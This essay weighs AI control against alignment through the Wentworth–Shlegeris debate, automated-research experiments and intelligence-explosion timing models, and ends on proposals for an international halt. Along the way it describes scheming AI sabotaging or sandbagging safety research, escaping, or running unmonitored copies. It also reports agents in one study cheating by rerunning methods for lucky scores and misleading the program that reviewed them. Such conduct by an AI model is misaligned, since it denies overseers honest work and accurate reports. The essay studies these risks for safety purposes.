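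Another commenter asked whether a system that made real breakthroughs in physics would produce slop about alignment. Wentworth thinks it would, because when the people training a system can't check its answers, they partly reward the ones that fit their own biases, and the system learns to give more of those. It could therefore become excellent at physics, where people can check answers and reward correct ones, while learning to tell alignment researchers that their favourite ideas will work.

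Shlegeris suggested a simple precaution for a question whose numerical answer would take a person eight hours to work out. You could run the AI twice, once on the original question and once on a reworded version, and ask it to explain its reasoning each time. To lie successfully, it would have to reach the same wrong answer both times by consistent reasoning, which Shlegeris thinks even the mathematician John von Neumann would find hard. Wentworth replied that the dangerous errors are systematic. If most experts make the same natural mistake, and the AI's training rewarded it for agreeing with them, it will probably make that mistake both times. He claims only that asking twice won't solve this problem, not that the problem is very hard to solve.

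### Two stages of risk

One commenter illustrated Wentworth's argument with made-up numbers. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that early systems cause a catastrophe and, if they don't, a 99 percent chance that superintelligence does. The chance of surviving both stages is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 percent. Removing the first risk raises this only to 1 percent, while cutting the second from 99 to 90 percent instead raises it to 9 percent.

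The commenter still concluded that both kinds of work are worth funding. They assumed that an extra billion dollars spent on either stage would roughly double the odds of getting through it, cutting the risk from 10 to 5 percent in the first stage or from 99 to 98 percent in the second.

| | First-stage risk | Second-stage risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 10% | 99% | 0.9% |
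| $1 billion more for control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion more for alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.8% |
| $1 billion more for control, if it also improves alignment research | 5% | 98% | 1.9% |

On these figures, a dollar spent on alignment does 18 times as much good as a dollar spent on control. But the 0.05 percentage points gained from control would still save four million of the world's eight billion people on average, at $250 each, so both are worth funding if there is enough money. For a researcher who has to choose one, alignment is the better choice unless control is much easier to make progress on than the commenter assumed.

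The last row of the table, which is not the commenter's, shows what happens if control also affects the second stage, the control agenda's main long-term hope. If safeguards keep early systems from sabotaging alignment research and so lower the second risk by even one percentage point, the money for control does slightly more good than the money for alignment. Wentworth would presumably leave the second risk at 99 percent, because he expects slop to spoil the research whether or not anyone sabotages it. The value of control therefore depends heavily on whether sabotage or honest error is more likely to ruin the research.

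### Sabotage and honest error

Shlegeris called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of control's limitations, but a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than about 20 percent of safety research effort. He thinks that stopping early systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research is robustly good, and that sceptics should have to show why people could ignore the problem. He also suggests that damage done by early systems might carry over into the second stage. For example, an escaped system might pressure developers into building a superintelligence they couldn't control when they would otherwise have waited. He counts getting useful research out of a scheming system as part of control, though he said that he and his colleagues had mostly studied the simpler problem of preventing catastrophes.

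Wentworth gave several reasons to expect less trouble from scheming in early systems. Developers may be able to catch it just by reading the systems' written reasoning, it may not arise by default, or the systems may fail to cooperate with one another. He also pointed out that slop already hindered the use of existing AI for alignment research far more than scheming did.

About eight months later, he wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement, but that neither had argued in depth against the other's central assumption. He expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

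The problems of slop and scheming also overlap. A scheming system can put its errors where its reviewers are weakest, so a team that can't catch honest mistakes is unlikely to catch deliberate ones. One commenter pointed out that even if slop is five or ten times as important as scheming, people may have to solve both before they can get careful research from slightly superhuman systems.

### Handing over to systems that are not superintelligent

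Greenblatt wants people to use controlled systems to build AIs that are trustworthy, and capable enough to replace every human who works on safety, but not superintelligent. This is a more modest target than aligning a superintelligence. People could then leave the remaining research and oversight to these AIs, a step known as handover. He accepts that this may take some new ideas, but doesn't think it needs new research agendas.

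This target is easier partly because people would be judging systems much closer to their own level. A critic argued that control could succeed only if controlled systems safely invented new research agendas. After Greenblatt replied, the critic agreed that his target made the prospects much better, but was still nervous about trusting any system enough to stop monitoring it. That worry is reasonable, because no human would check the work after a handover, and an error in judging the AIs' trustworthiness could affect everything they did next.

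People could get many of the benefits without a full handover. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), describes an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People could still review its work and step in when they found a problem. Carlsmith argues that people who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could also build an alignment MVP. They might be able to build the MVP even if they couldn't build the superintelligence directly. He admits, though, that even unlimited research at the level of human experts might not be enough.

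### Which research people can check

Carlsmith thinks some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. Sometimes evaluators only need to check whether a number has improved, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. In what he calls empirical alignment research, they have to interpret experiments, as biologists and physicists do. Researchers might, for instance, give a model a hidden objective and test which auditing methods reveal it. In conceptual research, people can't settle a question by experiment or proof before they have to act on the answer, so they can only think and argue about it. Such questions include whether a threat is realistic and whether an overall case for safety holds up. Carlsmith compares this work to philosophy and futurism, where people have a poor record of reaching agreement.

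He proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to find better ways to judge the conceptual work. Developers could, for example, keep some recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory would then try to reproduce those results with the AI's help, using debate or another form of scalable oversight. If they succeeded, this would be some evidence that the method works for people who can't judge the research directly.

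Developers could also study how an AI's good behaviour carries over from easy problems to harder ones. They might train it on problems of difficulty 1, check its work on problems of difficulty 2, and use the results to predict how it will do at difficulty 3, where they can't check. This seems sensible unless the AI is scheming and behaves well only where people can check.

Carlsmith says the idea of getting alignment research from scheming systems "should scare us". Such systems could sandbag, or deliberately hold back good work. He would prefer that developers avoid using them, and thinks any use should be temporary. He is more hopeful about getting empirical work from them than conceptual work, because people can check more of the empirical work.

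Even a mostly empirical programme ends in a conceptual judgement, because someone has to decide what the experiments together imply about a system nobody has run yet. Bowkis and colleagues base their warning on tasks like this, which they call fuzzy and hard to supervise.

### What automated researchers have done so far

The most encouraging evidence comes from work on failures that people already know how to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, had AI agents invent ways to train ten failures out of models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model, reading one another's results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of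 training on one chip.

A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. With two benchmarks, closing 40 percent of one gap and 90 percent of the other gives √(0.4 × 0.9), or 60 percent. The program also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

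For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. This suggests the approach depends on people having several good measures of the failure they want to prevent.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The experiment does show that agents can try far more methods than people can. The agents cost about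 $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

In a small test closer to the plan for later systems, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent in an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. However, the two Claude models were close in capability, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

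A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. The count includes only the cheating the monitor caught, and the researchers say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

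The results are much less encouraging for open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables differ from the data a model was built for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing credit. The researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results.

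They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, but they gave up on their best ideas too soon. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing it. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, had nearly all the same problems.

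One of these mistakes would be particularly dangerous in safety research. The agent working on data in tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The same reasoning could lead an agent to report that a model had no hidden goals after running a few tests for them.

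Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided work that is hard to check, and say their results may not apply to it. Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing such work, because no automatic score could determine whether the agents had answered their research questions. But the reviewers, who had spent months on those questions, found the papers plainly bad. The study shows that agents can do poor research without scheming, as Wentworth expects, but it doesn't show that such research would fool the people relying on it. That danger may grow as the agents' work gets more convincing. The study is also small, and the reviewers knew AI had written the papers.

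### Evidence of danger

Controlled systems might reduce the risk from superintelligence even if they couldn't solve alignment. Alex Mallen, replying to Wentworth, suggested that they could produce convincing evidence of the dangers of racing to build it, which would make people more cautious. This looks easier than solving alignment, since showing that one method fails doesn't require finding one that works. Other researchers could also repeat a demonstration in which a model deceives its overseers. A commenter doubted that fear would overcome the pressure of an arms race.

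In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit worries that control might make people less cautious. He thinks that even without control, society would eventually stop most of the systems that control would stop, because taking over the world is hard, but only after they had done visible damage. A moderately large disaster could persuade people to act before a much worse one. If a company instead caught the system internally, it might announce only that its safeguards had worked. Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back the ten-year flood but not the fifty-year flood. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so the fifty-year flood does more damage.

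A defender of control replied that outsiders would never see most of the dangerous things a system might do, such as running unmonitored copies of itself inside the company or sabotaging research. Only the company could catch these, so control should produce more evidence. The defender also didn't expect public accidents before it was too late. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 counts against this, since it became public and fell well short of a takeover.

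Kulveit answered that it matters who gets the evidence. Aviation became safer because fatal crashes led governments to act, and he doubts that an AI company would shut down a model because its own staff had caught it misbehaving. This is a good argument for making companies disclose what their safeguards catch, but a much weaker one against having safeguards, because without them a system might cause a catastrophe rather than a smaller incident that serves as a warning.

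### Help for capability research

Developers could also use controlled systems to build superintelligence sooner. Several people raised this objection in the discussion of Wentworth's post, and one argued that, without an agreement to pause, faster research wouldn't help solve alignment before superintelligence is built. Shlegeris replied that the same objection applies to anything that gives developers more options, though he granted that this doesn't make it wrong.

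Preventing sabotage would help alignment research more than it would help capability research if scheming early systems mainly sabotaged alignment research. They might do so because poor work is easier to notice in capability research, which has clearer measures of success. But they would also have a reason to want the alignment problem solved, because a superintelligence that didn't share their goals might destroy them along with humanity.

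Capability research may also be inherently easier to automate. In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a reader pointed out that developers can ultimately judge capability by objective measures such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. Alignment depends on fallible human judgement, and a failure might be final. Chen and colleagues worry that research could be slower if some failures appear only after a system has worked for days. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents struggled with open-ended AI research in general, which might hold back capability research too, but they don't know how much of capability research is open-ended.

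Suppose that, at the present pace, superintelligence is 10 years away and the alignment research it requires will take 20. If AI makes both capability and alignment research ten times as fast, superintelligence arrives after one year and the alignment research still takes two. Without a delay, alignment research would finish in time only if it sped up at least twice as much as capability research. But an equal speed-up still helps a developer who is willing to wait, because it shortens the necessary delay from 10 years to one.

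## How much time would an intelligence explosion leave?

Using early AI systems to make later ones safe works only if people have enough time between the two. That window runs from when AI systems can greatly speed up safety research to when they become too capable to control. Greenblatt and Shlegeris predict that the useful systems will come first, but that order doesn't determine how long the window lasts. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI systems would speed up the research that produces the next, so a window that would have lasted years at the present pace might last only months.

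### A condition for finishing in time

We can count both the width of the window and the unfinished safety work in years of research at the recent human pace. The safety work finishes in time if

safety work left ÷ its speed-up ≤ capability distance left ÷ its speed-up + deliberate delay.

The capability distance is the amount of progress between the first very useful systems and the first uncontrollable ones. The delay is any time during which developers hold back capability research while safety research continues.

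As an example with invented numbers, suppose the capability distance is three years and AI makes capability research ten times as fast. The window then lasts 0.3 years, or 3.6 months. If six years of safety work remain and AI makes that work five times as fast, it takes 1.2 years, or about 14 months. Developers would have to hold capability research back for almost 11 months for the safety work to finish in time. The table also uses invented numbers and changes one at a time.

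| Change to the example | Safety work takes | Window lasts | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 months | 3.6 months | 10.8 months |
| Three of the six years of safety work done beforehand | 7.2 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Safety research ten times as fast | 7.2 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Capability distance of six years | 14.4 months | 7.2 months | 7.2 months |
| Capability research only three times as fast | 14.4 months | 12 months | 2.4 months |

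The speed-ups in the condition are averages, so they don't show how long each stage of progress would take. Suppose capability research goes five times as fast during the first of the three years' worth of progress, ten times as fast during the second and thirty times as fast during the third. The window would last four months, but the final stage, when people would have the most capable assistants, would take only 12 days.

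The condition also assumes that AI can speed up all of the safety work. If a necessary experiment has to run for six months to show how a model behaves over long use, the work takes at least six months, however fast the AI thinks. Some of the work may also consist of people reaching agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will bring consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, and argues that people can't always leave these to later AI systems.

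### When research speeds itself up

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because new ideas may get harder to find or the self-improvement loop may run short of something else it needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the loop can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres, as long as the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. It therefore doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code.

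In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a study from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model a feedback loop in which only software improves and computing power stays fixed. Software "doubles" when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when another improvement is equally useful for research. The result depends mainly on r, the number of times software doubles when total research input doubles.

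Once AI does all the research, doubling the software also doubles the research workforce. If r is 2, the next doubling of software requires only 1.4 times as much total research as the last one did. The workforce has doubled, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is 0.5, the next doubling requires four times as much research and takes longer, even with twice the workforce. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Davidson and Houlden's full formula is

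next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)),

where p is about 0.3 at their median values. It allows for researchers getting in one another's way and for the fact that extra researchers don't bring extra computing power for experiments. Their median estimate of r is 1.2, which makes each doubling about 3.4 percent quicker than the one before.

The simulation starts when a company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much labour, but Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, because experiments still need chips. They assume that software had been doubling every three months, so the first doubling would take about 11 days. If r stayed at 1.2, doubling times would shrink so steadily that infinitely many doublings would fit into about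 11 months. Since software can't become infinitely good, they make r fall as software approaches a limit, which they put 6 to 16 years of progress away. If the limit is 40 doublings away, r drops below 1 after about seven doublings, and progress slows from then on.

They estimate a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would take a year or less, and a 40 percent chance that it would take four months or less. For ten years of progress, the chances are 20 and 10 percent. By these estimates, the 3.6-month window in the invented example is quite possible. They assume that nobody deliberately delays progress to understand the new systems or check that they are safe.

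They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers, and their estimate of r = 1.2 depends on a series of judgements. They began with data on computer vision, which gave 1.4. They raised this to 2.8 because better software makes AI smarter as well as cheaper, and then to 4 to account for improvements made after a model's initial training. Three other adjustments, for limited computing power and for ideas getting harder to find, lowered it to 3, then 1.7, then 1.2. Small changes in any of these judgements would put r below 1, and their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6.

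The window could be short even if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes 11 days and each later one takes 2 percent longer than the last. Twenty-four doublings would still take less than a year. By Davidson and Houlden's estimate, those doublings would equal three years of overall progress, because software has supplied only about half of recent progress and more computing power has supplied the rest. Even an intelligence explosion that soon fizzled out could therefore produce systems that people could no longer control.

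The window's width in years of progress is even harder to estimate. As a rough guide, Davidson and Houlden suggest that six years of progress might turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human. Control without alignment would probably have failed by then. If so, the window extends less than six years of progress beyond expert-level systems, and possibly much less.

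### What could slow the loop down

A new model takes time to train before it can help with research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that capability can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. Ord thinks such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. This is a good objection to the most extreme predictions, but it doesn't guarantee a long window. If each round took two months and doubled a system's abilities on some scale, six rounds would multiply them by 64 in a year. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version of their model in which some of the software progress goes into making training runs faster, and reached much the same conclusions.

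Experiments may be a tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research and development computing power on experiments, and only 10 percent on the final training of its models. If thinking can't replace experiments, a million AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. If they could design much smaller or better-chosen experiments, the limit would matter less. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an attempt to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, but it was inconclusive.

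AI might also run out of good data, or improve only some of the algorithms that matter. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls until AI starts improving the other process too.

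They think a spurt is most likely in "narrow" capabilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a machine can easily check the answer. Such a spurt could still produce dangerous abilities, because hacking depends heavily on programming. Conceptual safety research is hard to check. A narrow acceleration could therefore be especially bad for the time condition, because it would speed up capability research much more than some of the most important safety work.

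Better AI could loosen some of these limits by earning more money to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't become infinite, but the simulation suggests that feedback through the wider economy could keep progress accelerating after software alone had stalled. This feedback is slower because it requires building factories and data centres, so an intelligence explosion that left only a few months would have to be driven mainly by software.

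### How strong was the loop in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Roughly, if one extra point makes research 15 percent more productive, the algorithms become about 15 percent more efficient, which is enough to add another point, so each gain leads to another at least as large. If a point makes research only 9 percent more productive, the next gain is about 0.6 points and the one after that about 0.35, and the gains keep shrinking.

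Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and engineers at the company reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Sixteen gains of 9 percent multiply to about four. The researchers think the engineers very likely overestimated. If the true factor were two, near the top of what technical workers reported in another survey, the gain per point would be only about 4 percent.

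The threshold is uncertain too. The 15 percent figure assumes that algorithms became three times as efficient each year while research effort also tripled. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that algorithms improved tenfold a year. That would put the threshold at about 7 percent, and the loop might already be strong enough. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the nine researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The effect of each point has probably grown over time, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current effect.

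The most direct evidence comes from the companies' own figures. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models did 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only light human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025.

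These shares don't directly measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74 percent as long, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. At 80 percent, it would be five times as fast, and at 90 percent, ten times. In practice AI also helps people with the rest of the work, which would speed up research further. But a company may also have AI do extra work it would never have paid people to do, so the share could overstate the speed-up. Anthropic's 26 percent is therefore compatible with a modest acceleration so far, and with a much larger one soon if the share keeps rising.

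OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an autonomous AI "research intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. Lermen (2026), who reports these forecasts, cautions that they come from commercial laboratories. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have reached the intern stage. Its systems routinely completed research tasks that would have taken its staff days, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). An OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from about $50 in April to roughly $600 in late August. The researchers evidently found the agents worth using, but the chart doesn't show how much faster the researchers made discoveries.

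A test outside the companies gave a less dramatic result. METR based it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where 82 improvements had together made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each further 1 percent speedup took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, but they made only small contributions.

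This fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Agents could contribute to research on their own, but so far they had mostly done the easiest work. A robot could pick most of the apples in an orchard and still leave people to fetch the ones at the top. If reaching those apples limits the harvest, the robot's share of the picking is a poor guide to how much sooner the harvest will finish. More capable agents could change this quickly, however, and the models METR tested were not the strongest available by autumn 2026.

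Later in September, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, warned in a paper that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They wrote in a personal capacity. Stan reports that in some of the paper's tentative extrapolations, by mid-2028 AI completes research projects that now take months. If AI reached expert level, one developer might run an AI workforce equal to millions of top researchers.

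Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that the paper describes one scenario in which a year's advances take weeks, but calls an explosion far from certain. Limited computing power, diminishing returns, slow training runs or difficulty in automating the research could prevent one. The paper relies partly on the same company figures, so it doesn't independently confirm them. It does show that senior researchers inside the leading companies consider the possibility serious enough for governments to prepare for.

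### Where fast and slow expectations disagree

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, puts the chance of AI research running without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. The date of full automation doesn't determine how fast the research would then proceed. An early date would make the time condition harder to meet, mostly because people would have done less safety work beforehand.

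*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, gives a median forecast of eight months between an AI that codes better than any human and a superintelligent AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden equate that advance with six years of progress at the recent pace, so fitting it into eight months would require AI to improve about nine times as fast. They see a roughly 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's median forecast.

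According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms by more than about a factor of ten, which is roughly one year of overall progress. If they are right, the first of the three years of progress in the invented example would pass in 1.2 months, but the other two might take two years at the ordinary pace. The window would then last about 25 months, enough for the 14 months of safety work if AI still made that work five times as fast.

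Others doubt there will be much of a speed-up. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some participants saw AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software, while others expected rapid acceleration. IFP, a US think tank, found empirical support in August 2026 for rapid progress towards full automation, but found that its effect on the pace of capability progress was less well understood. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would become three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent.

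The argument that nobody could ever control a superintelligence is about how much safety work control would require. If no amount were enough, the left side of the condition would be infinite, and neither a slow explosion nor a finite delay would help. If the amount is merely large, timing matters a great deal. An explosion in 2040 might be just as short as one in 2028, but people would have had 12 more years to reduce the safety work left to do during it.

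## What does each position imply for securing control beforehand?

Nobody should build superintelligence soon, whether the remaining safety work is endless or just very long. But the difference matters a great deal for whether anyone should ever build it, and for which weaker systems developers may build in the meantime.

### If control is impossible

If Yampolskiy is right that a superintelligence would eventually get past any safeguard, no preparation is enough to control one, and people can stay in control only by never building one. They then need a way to prevent an intelligence explosion before it starts. It would be enough if they could find every project heading for superintelligence and stop it in time, for as long as anyone might try to build one.

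A critic could object to this plan with Yampolskiy's own reasoning, because a permanent ban is also a flawed safeguard that has to last forever. But a ban restrains people, who are no cleverer than the inspectors. If inspectors find an illegal project halfway through, the government can close it and tighten the rules, whereas overseers of a superintelligence might not get a chance to correct a failure.

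A permanent ban also gives up everything a superintelligence could do for people, which would be an enormous waste if Yampolskiy were wrong. Aguirre, who also calls superhuman general AI inherently uncontrollable, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that people can get most of what they want from "Tool AI". He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, so a tool may be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three. For example, a program that designs proteins very well but can do nothing else would qualify as Tool AI.

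The ban Aguirre wants is conditional, however. He allows that people may eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once they have the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely, and provided that humanity as a whole makes the decision. In practice, he sides with those who want a halt until control is ready.

### Halting until control is ready

The best-known advocate of a halt is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", but says a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert this. Since the prediction is about current methods, better methods could in principle end the need for a halt.

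In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists had reached a broad consensus that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it. Scientists could reach the consensus without a proof, so the undecidability theorems don't make the first condition impossible to meet. But they would have to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, so a safe method that companies might skip wouldn't be enough. If Yampolskiy is right, scientists may never agree, and the prohibition would become permanent. You can therefore support the prohibition without knowing whether he is right.

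Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how MIRI's technical governance team would put such a halt into practice. They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
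- Governments have strong controls against misuse and proliferation.
- A single project, under global monitoring, does the work with due caution.

They think this could take decades. A pause of five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short.

The halt would give researchers time, but they would probably struggle to build up a convincing record because they could test only systems far weaker than a superintelligence. Methods that work on those systems might fail on stronger ones.

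That objection is serious, but researchers are far from running out of things to learn from existing models. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes a halt, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). If they did run out, governments could raise the limit a little and look again.

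### How inspectors could verify a halt

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think another country would probably catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every state, with each able to check what the others are doing.

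The coalition would limit the size of training runs, measured in total arithmetic operations. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Inspectors could enforce these limits because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips that only a few companies can make. Under the proposal, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the upper limit in about two years.

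Limiting the chips isn't enough, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the monitoring threshold, so nobody would have to report the run. A single invention can also produce roughly two years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven.

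For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that the permitted training runs used only approved methods.

This is probably the weakest part of the plan. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper. If enough research continued in secret, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong and perhaps impossible.

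OpenAI's leaders made a broader version of this objection in 2023, when they wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and that even this might not work (Cuthbertson, 2023, *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*). Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict some nuclear research. They also think the alternative is worse, because a private company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. Their reply is convincing if superintelligence is close. If it is many decades away, people would bear the burdens of monitoring long before they got any benefit.

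Amodei objects that a halt would be infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he adds that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His worry about authoritarian states is a good argument against a halt that binds only democracies, but a much weaker one against an agreement that China helps to enforce, unless China cheats. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to either tolerate the risk of a secret project or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

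They also admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, and propose building up to it in stages, which could take too long. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #194* that in November 2026 Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months".

### How competition undermines control

Aguirre argues that the race to build these systems makes large-scale risks nearly inevitable, even if the systems stay under control. Companies hope to capture a significant share of the world's roughly $100 trillion in annual economic output by replacing human workers. Governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. Each competitor believes that it would use the power more responsibly than the others.

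Suppose two companies each decide whether their AI must wait for human approval before it acts. These invented figures show what each would earn.

| | Company B waits | Company B doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A waits** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 15 |
| **Company A doesn't wait** | A earns 15, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

A and B each earn more by not waiting, whatever the other does, so neither waits and each earns 6 instead of 10. People also lose control of both systems, even though the safeguards work perfectly and neither company wants this result.

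A fine of 6 for not waiting would solve the problem, since 15 − 6 is less than 10 and 6 − 6 is less than 3. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the fine would have to be 12 to have the same effect. Competition therefore doesn't make control impossible, but it means technical safeguards also need rules and inspectors. Competition would matter much less if safeguards cost almost nothing.

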